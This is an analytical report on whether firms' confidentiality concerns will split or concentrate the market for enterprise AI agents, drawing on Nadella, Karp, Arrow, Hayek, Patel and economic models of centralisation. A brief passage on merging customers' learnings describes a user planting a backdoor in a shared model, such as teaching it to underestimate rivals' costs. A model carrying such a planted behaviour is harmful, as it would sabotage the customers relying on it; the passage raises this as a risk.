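# Whether enterprise confidentiality demands fragment or concentrate the market for AI agents

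## What an AI agent learns about a company, and what could become concentrated

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work for a firm, using the firm's files and software. It runs on a language model, which firms commonly rent from the company that developed it, called the provider. To do the work well, the agent needs information that the firm hides from its competitors, such as costs, designs and plans, and the same provider may also serve those competitors. People disagree about how this affects the market for AI agents. Some expect firms to reject any AI system that also works for a rival, which would keep many separate systems in business. Others expect one provider to learn from all its customers and pull ahead. Still others expect rivals to share a provider and trust contracts and technical barriers to keep their data apart.

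These forecasts all depend on what an AI system "learns" about a company, but people use that word for very different things.

### What goes into a bid

*German startup Atira raises $17.5 million to streamline cumbersome industrial sales process* (Kahn, 2026) describes how makers of fire trucks, rail-maintenance machinery and electric-vehicle chargers receive requests for bids that can run to thousands of pages. Sales engineers, technical specialists and lawyers then exchange drafts for weeks or months before anyone can quote a price. Atira, a Munich startup, sells agents that do much of this work. Its platform connects to the manufacturer's record of dealings with buyers, to the system that tracks its orders, stock and costs, and to the software that works out possible product configurations and their prices. The agents read the request, pick out the main requirements, flag specifications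 the company cannot meet, and draft the technical documents and pricing options.

Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to respond to RFPs* (requests for proposals) describes a similar agent that works in five steps. The agent reads the request, searches the firm's earlier proposals, rewrites a suitable one to fit, examines what the buyer usually spends, and suggests a price based on the type of work and the firm's past prices. A competitor who saw the material from the last two steps would know roughly what the firm planned to charge and could bid just below it.

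The material reaches the model piece by piece, through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, for instance for the prices of the last ten gearbox orders. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, the model only makes the request. The customer's own code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, such as opening a file or querying a database, and return the result to the conversation. A log of the tool calls behind one bid can reveal more than the finished bid, because it records which old projects the bid was based on and which costs went into the price.

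Employees then review the draft. Suppose a sales engineer changes the delivery time from fourteen weeks to twenty because one workshop always falls behind in autumn, and a director takes four percent off the price because this buyer never accepts a first offer. Perhaps no document the firm owns records either fact. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was referring to this sort of information when he warned that models learn from the "exhaust" of everyday use: prompts, tool calls and especially corrections. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the remedy he recommends, private cloud environments with software for switching between providers. That is a good reason to check his account of where the data goes, though his description of what it contains is harder to fault.

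### Four meanings of "learning"

Friedman, in *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, replies to Nadella by separating processing, retention, learning by the provider, and training.

Processing happens every time the model answers. The computer that runs the model takes in the request, the old proposals and the price list, and produces a draft. If that computer belongs to the provider or a cloud company, the manufacturer has disclosed its prices to another company's machine, even if it keeps no copy.

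Retention means that a copy of the text survives, perhaps in a log the provider keeps to detect abuse or in storage the customer asked for. Retained text can sit on a server for a month without altering any model, but during that time an employee who reviews flagged material may read it, or an intruder may copy it. Some customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing them.

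A provider can also learn from aggregate use, and people do much of this learning. Its engineers might notice that bid agents often fail on tables that span several pages, and improve table handling for every customer without needing any manufacturer's prices. Friedman includes usage patterns, safety analysis and customers' feature requests in this category.

Training uses the text itself to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. According to Friedman, a correction such as the twenty-week delivery time changes a general model only if the provider logs the interaction, retains it, selects it for training and builds it into a later update. The large providers' standard business contracts generally rule out training unless the customer consents.

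### Weights, memory and fine-tuning

A model with fixed weights does not change during inference, the process of answering a request, and Microsoft accordingly describes the models on its Azure cloud as stateless. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities it assigns to possible responses given its weights θ and its context c, the text it has in front of it. If Firm A's agent finishes a bid and Firm B's agent calls the same model a second later, Firm B gets its answer from the same θ. Firm A's prices are not in θ, and they are not in Firm B's context either, provided that the software around the model keeps the two contexts apart.

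Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, adds that ill-intentioned users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every piece of user feedback.

Yet agents do appear to remember, because the system saves notes in a separate database, called stored memory, and copies the relevant ones back into the context when a similar task comes up. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025) makes the same distinction for one commercial service. Its base models keep nothing from ordinary requests, while optional features, such as conversation threads and searchable file stores, save data within the customer's own Azure resource.

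Notes of this kind can improve an agent's performance considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent with fixed weights 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four attempts at each, and about 700 policy documents to search. In one condition, the agent was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule for next time. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines), the success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory in the first condition and 2.6 times in the second.

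The agent met the same tasks again in each round, whereas no two bids are quite alike, and the researchers work for The Memory Company, whose product they were testing. These are reasons for caution, but the gap between verdicts and corrections supports one of Nadella's claims, that corrections are an unusually valuable part of the exhaust.

In the same experiment, models also benefited from notes that a different model had written. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 6.6 percentage points more often with Mistral Large's notes than without memory, and Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from Claude Sonnet 5's notes. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another model worse. Where the transfer works, a manufacturer that holds its own notes could change providers and keep part of what its agent had learned, which would lower its switching cost (what a customer loses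 or must spend when it changes supplier). The system Tablan and colleagues describe makes whatever one agent writes available to every agent connected to the same memory, but isolates separate memories from each other. A software supplier could therefore set up one memory per manufacturer or a single memory for all of them. With a single memory, Firm B's agent could benefit from Firm A's corrections without anybody training a model.

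Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, does alter weights. In a popular low-cost form, the developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Transformer says an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so each customer can have its own. Adapters suit small adjustments better than whole new skills.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two routes on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. Keeping past attempts in the context raised a small model's average success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent, and updating an adapter as well raised it to 51.6 percent. Those tasks were graded automatically, whereas a firm learns the result of a bid weeks or months later and may never find out why it lost, so a bid agent would probably improve more slowly. It can still specialise in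 one firm's affairs while the base model stays the same for everyone else. Economists call this kind of improvement within-user learning. This report calls it within-customer learning, meaning that a product improves for one customer through that customer's own use.

Continual learning, a model's lasting improvement from its work after release, would remove the pause between using a model and training it. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) and *Memento-Skills* (2026) both propose agents whose stored memory grows while the base model stays unchanged, and everything above still applies to those agents. But if the model's own weights change as it works, and all customers share those weights, Firm A's correction on Tuesday could affect Firm B's bid on Wednesday. Giving each customer its own copy or adapter would prevent this.

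Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) argue in *Why We Need Continual Learning* for models that learn by updating their weights, but they list serious obstacles. Sensitive information is much harder to filter out of weights than out of retrieved text, no known operation cleanly removes it afterwards, and nobody can permanently certify a model that keeps changing. Both write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and want to see startups in this field, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

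### Three things that could concentrate

Capability is what a model can do for any customer before it sees that customer's material, such as keeping track of a thousand pages of specifications or calculating a quotation correctly. Customer knowledge is the information a system has about one firm's affairs, methods and plans, such as which workshop falls behind in autumn. Across-customer learning is the use of many customers' data to improve the product for everyone. For example, a supplier that could study the won and lost bids of fifteen manufacturers might discover that railway buyers reject offers without a maintenance schedule, and have its agents include one for all fifteen. Atira had signed about fifteen customers by September 2026, so a supplier of its kind could have the data for such learning if its customers permitted it.

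Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, base their model of competition on the difference between pooling many customers' data and learning from one customer's repeated use. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, presents the two as separate feedback loops. When a firm pools data, more customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. When it learns from each customer separately, a customer's use improves the product for that customer, who then uses it more. Pooling can widen a large supplier's lead over a small one. Separate learning ties each customer to its current supplier, whatever the supplier's size, unless the customer can take the accumulated notes with it.

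Capability and customer knowledge need not concentrate together. For example, twenty competing fire truck makers might all run their bid agents on one provider's model because it reads specifications best. Each keeps its old bids, notes and adapter in a store that no other maker can reach. The provider neither trains on this material nor studies it, so no across-customer learning takes place. One company then supplies all the capability, while customer knowledge stays in twenty separate places, much as it did before anyone bought an agent.

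If the provider trains on won and lost bids, it accumulates across-customer learning, even though each maker's store remains closed to the other nineteen. If the twenty makers instead use twenty different models but buy their bid software from one company that pools the lessons, that company holds the across-customer learning, but no single company holds the capability.

### Measuring concentration

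Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index approaches zero in a market with many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. American agencies generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the agencies kept at the start of the second Trump administration, as The Global Legal Post reports.

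Two invented markets show how it behaves. In one, three large providers hold 40, 30 and 20 percent, and ten small ones hold 1 percent each:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10 × 1² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 10 = 2,910

The market is highly concentrated despite its thirteen providers, because the ten small ones contribute only 10 points between them. In the other market ten providers hold 10 percent each:

10 × 10² = 1,000

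That is the bottom of the moderate range. If two of the ten firms merged, the index would rise to 1,200, as the Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, shows in an example about widget makers. A market can count as highly concentrated long before any firm has a monopoly. Five equal firms, for example, give an index of 2,000 by the arithmetic in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*.

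The result depends on what the shares measure. The twenty fire-truck makers all use one model, so the index for the supply of capability is 10,000. If each maker is assumed to hold 5% of all customer knowledge, the index for customer knowledge is 20 × 5² = 500. The second number is only an illustration, since nobody sells such knowledge by the unit and the makers' stores of it would differ in value. But an index of spending on AI models, however accurate, describes only the supply of capability.

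A firm that insists on confidentiality might choose a provider that none of its rivals uses, wall off its own store of information at a provider they all share, or forbid that provider to learn from its data. Depending on the choice, secrecy could divide the supply of capability, the customer knowledge that agents build up, or the learning that passes from one customer to the next.

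## The case that secrecy will keep AI systems separate

The argument that secrecy will keep the market divided has five steps:

1. The knowledge that gives a firm its advantage is local to that firm, and the firm keeps it confidential.
2. An AI agent needs that knowledge to do valuable work.
3. Firms will not let the knowledge reach their competitors, whether directly or through an AI system that the competitors also use.
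4. Therefore no single AI system will see the knowledge of every firm.
5. Therefore the market for AI agents will stay divided among many systems.

Its best-known advocates are Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-software company Palantir, though each supplies only some of the steps.

Any of these steps could fail. Step 1 covers only part of the material a bid agent uses, because much of it, such as engineering standards, is common to the whole trade. Step 2 weakens if a firm can get good value from an agent while withholding the most sensitive work, for instance by having it check specifications while a director sets the price. Step 3 equates keeping data from a rival with refusing to use the rival's provider, but only refusing the provider adds to the number of systems in use.

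Step 4 may be true but matter little. If five manufacturers trade their data for a discount, a provider could learn from that data what railway buyers want, without seeing anything from the other fifteen.

The largest gap is between steps 4 and 5. A model that learned from every firm's secrets might well dominate the market, but a provider with better researchers or more computing power could also win every customer without them, by building the best model from public and purchased data.

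### Nadella's answer in 2025

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if one widely used model kept learning from every job it did. Nadella replied that if a single model were the only one in broad use, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop."

He doubted this would happen. He expected continual learning to produce some network effects, but not in every domain, region, market segment and category at once. He compared models to databases. People always ask whether one database could serve every purpose, he said, but companies keep using different kinds for different jobs.

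That answer doesn't depend on secrecy. Companies use several kinds of database because their tasks differ, and a provider that specializes in legal work might beat a general one even if law firms published all their files.

Microsoft's share of the market for AI coding agents fell from well above half to under a quarter in one year, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the second interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026). Nadella attributed the drop mainly to Anthropic, which had arrived with a better model and a more autonomous way of using it. The market divided because a competitor improved the product, and another such improvement could concentrate it again.

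Nadella had allowed for this earlier in the 2025 interview, when he said that a model far better than all the others would take the whole market. He counted on two things to prevent that: competition and an "open source check", meaning that capable open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Dylan Patel had just pointed out that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose during 2025 from well below 40 percent to more than 60 percent, even though there were more Chinese open models than ever. Open models were not yet holding margins down, at least at the top of the market.

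### The sovereignty of a firm

Secrecy became a prominent concern in January 2026, when Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He predicted that people would soon talk a great deal about "the sovereignty of a firm", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). His concern was tacit knowledge, which employees gain from experience and may never have written down. In his view, a firm that cannot put this knowledge into the weights of a model it controls has no sovereignty and is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere." He thought the location of the data centre mattered least. He also cited the economist David Ricardo and said that firms, like countries, have comparative advantages they need to preserve.

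Laurence Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, asked whether everyone would be using one dominant model in five or ten years. Nadella answered that "at this point" there were many models, and that a firm could combine them and distil them (train its own model on their outputs). His answer is a fair description of 2026, but it does not settle whether one model will dominate in the 2030s.

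In the same conversation, Nadella told Europeans to worry less about protecting data at home and more about whether their industrial companies can get data from the rest of the world. The advice is sensible for a machine maker, but the data it wants belongs to other firms, and Nadella is advising those firms to guard their data.

His essay *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* followed on 14 June. International Business Times UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* reported that it had more than 28 million views. A long extract in Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) describes what he calls a learning loop, which he wants companies to build. It includes private evals, which are a company's own tests of whether a model achieves the results that matter to the business. It also includes a private reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises on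 records of the company's real work and improves by being scored on the results, and a knowledge base that makes the company's past decisions searchable.

A fire-truck maker could build such a system from its old requests, its engineers' corrections and its record of won and lost bids. Each better bid would provide better material for the next round of training. Nadella calls AI capability that a firm builds and owns this way its "token capital". As a test of control, he proposes that a company should be able to replace its "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up.

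Nadella also predicts in the essay that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a few models capturing all the value. He compares that outcome to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies. But the comparison weakens his prediction, because by his own account the backlash came after those economies had been hollowed out.

He gave Stratechery a more economic reason to expect many models. He argued that two frontier models would be enough if there were only two firms, but that with as many firms as today, or more, each will need its own token capital, including "some set of weights". This is a good argument for many sets of adapted weights, but it does not settle how many base models there will be, since a thousand firms could each train a small adapter for the same one.

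### Arrow's paradox and its reversal

Nadella's July 2026 essay on his blog SN Scratchpad, *The Reverse Information Paradox*, takes its title from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose an inventor offers to sell a manufacturer a cheaper way to weld a chassis. The manufacturer cannot tell what the method is worth until it hears the details, but once it has heard them, it no longer needs to pay.

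Arrow noted that the problem would disappear if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information, as a patent holder does. But he doubted that the law could ever protect information completely, because anyone who uses it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees carry it to new jobs.

In Nadella's reversal, the buyer gives the knowledge away. A company that pays for an AI model must also reveal what it knows to make the model useful, and the better the results it wants, the more it has to reveal. Meanwhile, the company finds out very little about what the seller has learned about it. Nadella objects in particular that AI providers train on public data while restricting customers who want to train models on the outputs they have bought.

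His remedy is a "trust boundary" around a company's data, records of work, tests, adapted weights and memory. Nothing may cross this boundary without consent. He also expects companies to demand the right to train their own models on the outputs they pay for.

The reversal is inexact. In Arrow's case, disclosure alone is enough to cause the loss, because the manufacturer cannot forget the welding method after hearing it. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing by itself, so the buyer's loss depends on whether the provider stores the price list or trains on it. Arrow's remark about productive use does fit AI agents very well, because a sales engineer cannot correct a bid without showing the agent what a correct bid looks like.

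Arrow argued that once information exists, distributing it freely is most efficient, so difficulty in keeping it private is an advantage. He would therefore not have welcomed a market in which secrecy divides existing knowledge. He also saw a "strong case for centralized decision making" where buyers cannot judge information in advance. But he recognised that free distribution gives nobody a reason to invest in producing information. A manufacturer that expected its corrections to help its rivals might make them less carefully. Arrow's analysis explains why firms would want to keep their information separate, but it doesn't give grounds for expecting them to succeed.

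### Hayek on local knowledge

Nadella also describes what a firm learns as its "particular intelligence, in Hayek's sense". In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". Knowing that the workshop falls behind every autumn is an example. Planners rely on statistics, which have to group together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may determine what someone should do. Hayek concluded that society cannot solve its economic problem by passing all this knowledge to a central board, and that the people who know the circumstances must make the decisions.

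Hayek supports the first step of the argument less well than he appears to, because he and Nadella are worried about opposite things. For Hayek, local knowledge stays dispersed because nobody can transmit it to the centre. Nadella warns that it is already leaking there, "trace by trace, correction by correction". If Hayek is right about the sales engineer's knowledge, the provider cannot collect it and the firm has little need to guard it. If agents can collect it, the firm has every reason to guard it, but Hayek's obstacle is gone and only the firm's own refusal, in step 3, would keep the knowledge dispersed.

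Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think that AI may remove the obstacle. In their model, powerful AI codifies local knowledge that used to be inseparable from the people who held it, and makes it easier to process large amounts of information in one place. As Goldfarb summarises in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, headquarters gains access to what its local managers know and no longer has to leave decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, but also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

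This seriously challenges any forecast that relies on Hayek, but it applies only partly to AI providers. A head office can order a branch to connect its records to a central system, whereas Anthropic has to offer a fire-truck maker terms that the maker will accept.

In *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a 2023 Khaleej Times column, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that even an all-powerful language model could handle the knowledge Hayek had in mind. But he pointed out that the companies leading AI development were in the business of centralising information, so markets might stop keeping knowledge dispersed even if central planning remained impossible.

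### Karp and the means of production

Karp makes the case more angrily in CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). He said on 1 July 2026 that technically minded customers want to know that they own "the means of production", and want control over their computing, models, data and "alpha", an investors' term for above-market returns that he uses to mean a company's competitive edge. He described businesses as "livid" because they pay for AI that creates no value while the provider learns their trade.

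He wants customers to ask a provider, among other things, "Are you going to enter our business?" This changes step 3, because the feared competitor is now the provider. A barrier between two customers' data does not reassure a company that expects its provider to become a rival, so that company has a much stronger reason to use a different provider or run its own model.

Karp does not insist on that, though. He told CNBC that a closed frontier model would also do, provided customers could find out whether the provider was keeping their data. He also said that Palantir sells software for switching between models. Palantir's nine-point post on "AI sovereignty" is stricter. The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes one of its points, "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate."

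By August, Karp was claiming in a letter to shareholders that the market was shifting and that Palantir's customers "have declined to become vassal states of the language labs", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Palantir's Q2 shines, CEO Karp says it's benefiting from LLM economics revolt* (2026). Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (2026) reported that the company's revenue had grown by 93 percent and that other AI companies dispute the charge that they steal customers' data. The growth shows strong demand for Palantir's software, but it is weaker evidence that the market is splitting up, because those customers now all share Palantir as a supplier.

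### An ecosystem of firms

A related argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on secrecy. A company that develops advanced AI needs investors' money, chips, data centres (often owned by others), and other firms to adapt its model to hospitals, factories and banks. These partners will want a share of the returns and some influence over the developer. Nadella made part of this case to Patel, arguing that a provider that tries to own every category of product will drive away the software companies that would have built on its model. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, summarises Nadella's view that lasting advantage comes more from connecting AI to an organisation's data and working methods than from access to a particular model.

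The argument gives good reason to expect many companies to earn money from AI, but it is weaker evidence about how many will supply the underlying models. Speaking to Stratechery, Nadella compared general models to Windows, which kept improving while Adobe and Autodesk built their own products on it. Those companies prospered while most personal computers ran Windows for decades.

### What firms will do and what they should do

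In a 2025 interview, Nadella predicted that no model would see everything. His 2026 essays are mostly advice, but their forecast points toward concentration. If learning flows only from customers to providers, he writes in July, value "converges toward the owners of the learning infrastructure". He wants companies to build boundaries because he thinks they aren't doing so yet.

The advice can therefore be sound even if the prediction is wrong. A company might gain from running its own learning loop and still decide that it lacks the staff, or that a standard product is good enough. Companies that move to models they can control may also have other motives. Nolan reports that open models accounted for 29 percent of traffic through a service run by the software company Vercel, and that Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, saw customers turning to them to save money as well as to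 gain transparency.

Even if every company followed the advice, the market might not divide. If all twenty fire-truck makers kept their own tests, notes and records and could change models in an afternoon, they might all choose the best model available and all switch when a better one appeared. The provider would have little power to raise prices, which would benefit its customers, but there would still be only one provider at a time.

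### The sellers of the remedy

Critics pointed out that the advice suits the people giving it. The Next Web points out that Palantir installs software and AI models on customers' own premises, and packages open models from the chip company Nvidia for governments under the label "sovereign". Unhyped AI argues in *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* that Microsoft needs to avoid a future in which only a few model developers capture the value of business AI, because it would then depend on them.

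The self-interest is plain, but several of the same critics accept the underlying point. The Next Web calls Palantir's core claim reasonable, and Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, describes Microsoft as "the ecosystem business" but still thinks Nadella is "probably right". Nolan notes that Microsoft has also put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose something in a revolt against those providers. Adam Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, defends Karp by arguing that providers' promises may not cover the intermediate reasoning a model produces, which anyone can check against the contracts. Fish also has an interest in the argument, because he sells data software that works without the cloud.

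The objection is stronger against claims that outsiders can't check. Karp told CNBC that his customers are furious but that many do not want to say so in public. His account may be accurate, but he also said in the same interview, "I'm profiting from this". Companies' purchases are better evidence of how worried they are.

### A boundary inside somebody else's cloud

Nadella advises companies to build their learning environments "within the tenant boundary". A tenant is one customer's separate part of a shared computing system, so most companies' learning environments would sit in a cloud company's data centre. He told Stratechery that Microsoft wants to build "a multi-tenant learning system" in which each customer improves its own AI. He also agreed that the deepest customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own models. A manufacturer that spent three years training one of those models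 might end up depending on Microsoft instead of OpenAI.

Palantir's customers face a similar risk. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* argues that the means of production include the "pipes" as well as the models, and some European governments seem to agree. A French intelligence service has replaced Palantir with a domestic supplier, and the German military has avoided the company.

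The first of two good replies is that dependence and disclosure are different harms. A cloud company that hosted all twenty manufacturers in closed tenants could raise its prices, but no manufacturer would learn what another charges for a fire truck.

The other reply is that a careful company can keep much of its system portable. Nadella recommends separating the orchestration layer, which assigns work to models and supplies them with data, from any single model. He told Stratechery that customers can tune an open-weight model elsewhere and use it in Microsoft's Copilot. In an experiment by Tablan and colleagues, one model benefited from another's notes, which suggests that stored memory can sometimes move too. Adapted weights are harder to move because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained for.

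Even the ability to switch may be more limited in practice. Nadella said that Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent for office work, could run on models from several providers, but Stratechery added a note that Microsoft's own documentation still listed only Anthropic's. His test of sovereignty also covers only whether a company could replace its model, so a company could pass it with five models from five providers, all running on Azure, and have no practical way to leave Azure.

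## The case that one provider will learn from everyone

Nobody can merge what a sales engineer has learned in thirty years at one fire-truck maker with what an engineer at a rival firm knows. In the 2025 interview with Nadella, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models would not have this limit. If models learn on the job as people do, copies of one model could work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and then "amalgamate their learnings" into that model. Its developer would own a system with experience of every occupation.

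The argument challenges Nadella's main defence, that a company can always swap one model for another. Swapping is easy while the leading models have similar abilities, but it becomes much harder if one model has drafted bids for every manufacturer in Europe and the others have drafted only a few hundred bids.

### Why notes might not be enough

Patel's forecast depends on models learning from experience by updating their weights. Today's agents mostly store what they learn in notes, which a firm can keep itself. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an August 2026 essay, Patel doubts that notes are enough. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays for one session, writes down what they learned, and hands the notes to the next. No matter how long the line is, the notes won't let the last student play well at the first attempt, because the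 skill has to build up in a player's brain. Patel thinks many workplace skills are like this.

The saxophone analogy works better for skills than for facts. An agent can learn that a workshop falls behind every autumn by reading one sentence, with no practice. Judging which of a buyer's thousand requirements are negotiable may take practice, as playing the saxophone does. If written notes are enough for most office work, much of what an agent learns will stay in a store that the customer controls, and Patel's argument will be much weaker.

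### How a lead would grow

Suppose one provider's model is slightly better than the rest when continual learning arrives. Firms with difficult and valuable work choose it. Their employees correct its mistakes, and the corrections change the model instead of disappearing when the session ends. The improved model attracts more firms with harder work, and their corrections improve it further.

Today, heavy use of a model mainly brings its provider money, which competitors can also raise. They would find it much harder to get a year of corrected bids from another provider's customers.

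Patel expects this to push providers to release models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. Under continual learning, it would have missed four months of customers' corrections, and a competitor with a worse model could have used that time to catch up. The provider with the most work passing through its model therefore benefits most from the loop, even if another provider started with a better model. A company with a mediocre model and many existing customers could also start the loop.

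Patel also expects switching costs to rise. He can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. But once a model has spent months learning how a firm works, replacing it will be like replacing an experienced employee with a newcomer who needs training, so the provider can charge more.

This second effect is within-customer learning. If four providers each held a quarter of the market when this learning began, lock-in alone would tend to keep all four in place and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 4 × 25² = 2,500. The loop can turn four providers into one only if there is across-customer learning.

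Another of Patel's predictions implies several specialised leaders rather than a single winner. He counts fewer than five prominent AI systems today, all similar because their developers trained them on roughly the same data. He expects them to diverge as they gain different experience, so one might become the best at engineering bids and another at contract law. Nadella made a similar prediction when he compared models to databases.

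### Merging what separate copies have learned

Patel admits that he is glossing over the difference between updating one customer's weights and pooling many customers' updates in a main model. He writes that pooling may be technically harder. He expects developers to solve it in time but does not explain how.

Suppose Firm A's copy of an agent learns to add six weeks to autumn delivery times because A's workshop is slow then, while Firm B's copy learns that autumn is B's quickest season. Both copies also learn that railway buyers reject offers without a maintenance schedule. A merged model should keep the lesson about railway buyers and drop the other two, which are confidential and wrong for other firms. The difficulty is that nothing in the weights distinguishes the general lesson from the firm-specific ones.

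Patel adds that a malicious user could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in the main model. For example, a dishonest manufacturer might try to teach the shared model to underestimate costs in its rivals' bids.

With existing methods, a provider could avoid merging weights by training the main model on all its customers' sessions together. But it would have to keep the text of those sessions, which many customers refuse to allow.

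### Whether local knowledge can travel

Patel assumes that an AI model can absorb what experienced people know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out what would happen inside a firm if that were true. They model a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés, and compare central with local ownership of the cafés. Ownership matters because it affects how hard each manager works at things no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes.

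Two quantities decide the matter. The first, λ, is at least 1 and measures how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of that effort's value (with one café) that the manager could realise without headquarters. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to:

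- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns one

Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership also strengthens headquarters' incentives, so it is more productive whenever this condition holds. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), joint control would have to raise the return on effort by more than 60 percent to meet the condition.

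The model includes Hayek's objection as an assumption that local knowledge cannot leave the manager who has it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when its manager is absent, because nobody else knows how to run it. This removes the advantage λ from the comparison, so local ownership is better. AI that turns the manager's knowledge into records and model weights restores λ.

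Headquarters must also be able to process all those records. With N branches, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With twenty branches and α = 0.2, a headquarters needs λ above 4.9 if it can handle only five branches, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all twenty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises this capacity, K, because models can read far more at once than any group of managers.

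They find early versions of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples.

An AI provider with twenty fire-truck makers as customers resembles that headquarters in one respect, since its model could process the records of all twenty. But the parties in the café model choose the ownership that maximizes their total output, then share the gains. Fire-truck makers compete for the same orders, so a lesson that improves all twenty makers' bids may leave most of them no better off, and the maker that supplied it worse off.

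Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that would keep some knowledge local, including rare situations with too little data to learn from and laws that block large pools of data. Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also spread outward from the centre, since AI might give a local restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a chain's head office. He adds that AI developers will have limited power to centralise as long as several models compete.

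### Paying for consent and penalising refusal

Even if knowledge can be transferred between firms, they have to allow it. Patel expects companies to see the danger of lock-in and try to avoid it, but he thinks providers will make it harder to refuse. They may subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, especially sessions of difficult and economically important work, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from companies that refuse.

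Each maker has more reason to accept such an offer as others accept it. Suppose fifteen of the twenty makers agree, and the provider's best model learns from them how railway buyers judge offers. The remaining five have protected their price lists, but their understanding of railway buyers no longer gives them an advantage, and they now pay more for a weaker model.

*BLACK BOX ABSORPTION* (Cao, 2025), a conceptual paper without data, describes another pressure to use AI tools. A firm that avoids them immediately notices slower work and lost opportunities, while the risk that a provider will absorb its ideas is uncertain, delayed and hard to see. Each firm may therefore act sensibly by using the tools, even though firms collectively give away something valuable.

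Patel's bargain is a good answer to the argument that secrecy will divide the market, but its weakness is the size of the subsidy it would need, which Patel does not estimate. A discount on AI may look small beside the profit on a single large order. Firms might well let a provider train on their routine technical drafting but not on their pricing work.

### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

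A provider might also want its customers' knowledge so it can compete with them. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Stanford law students Dinneen and Vagle (2026) use the title phrase for the practice of extracting information from a customer's use of AI and then building products that compete with the customer's.

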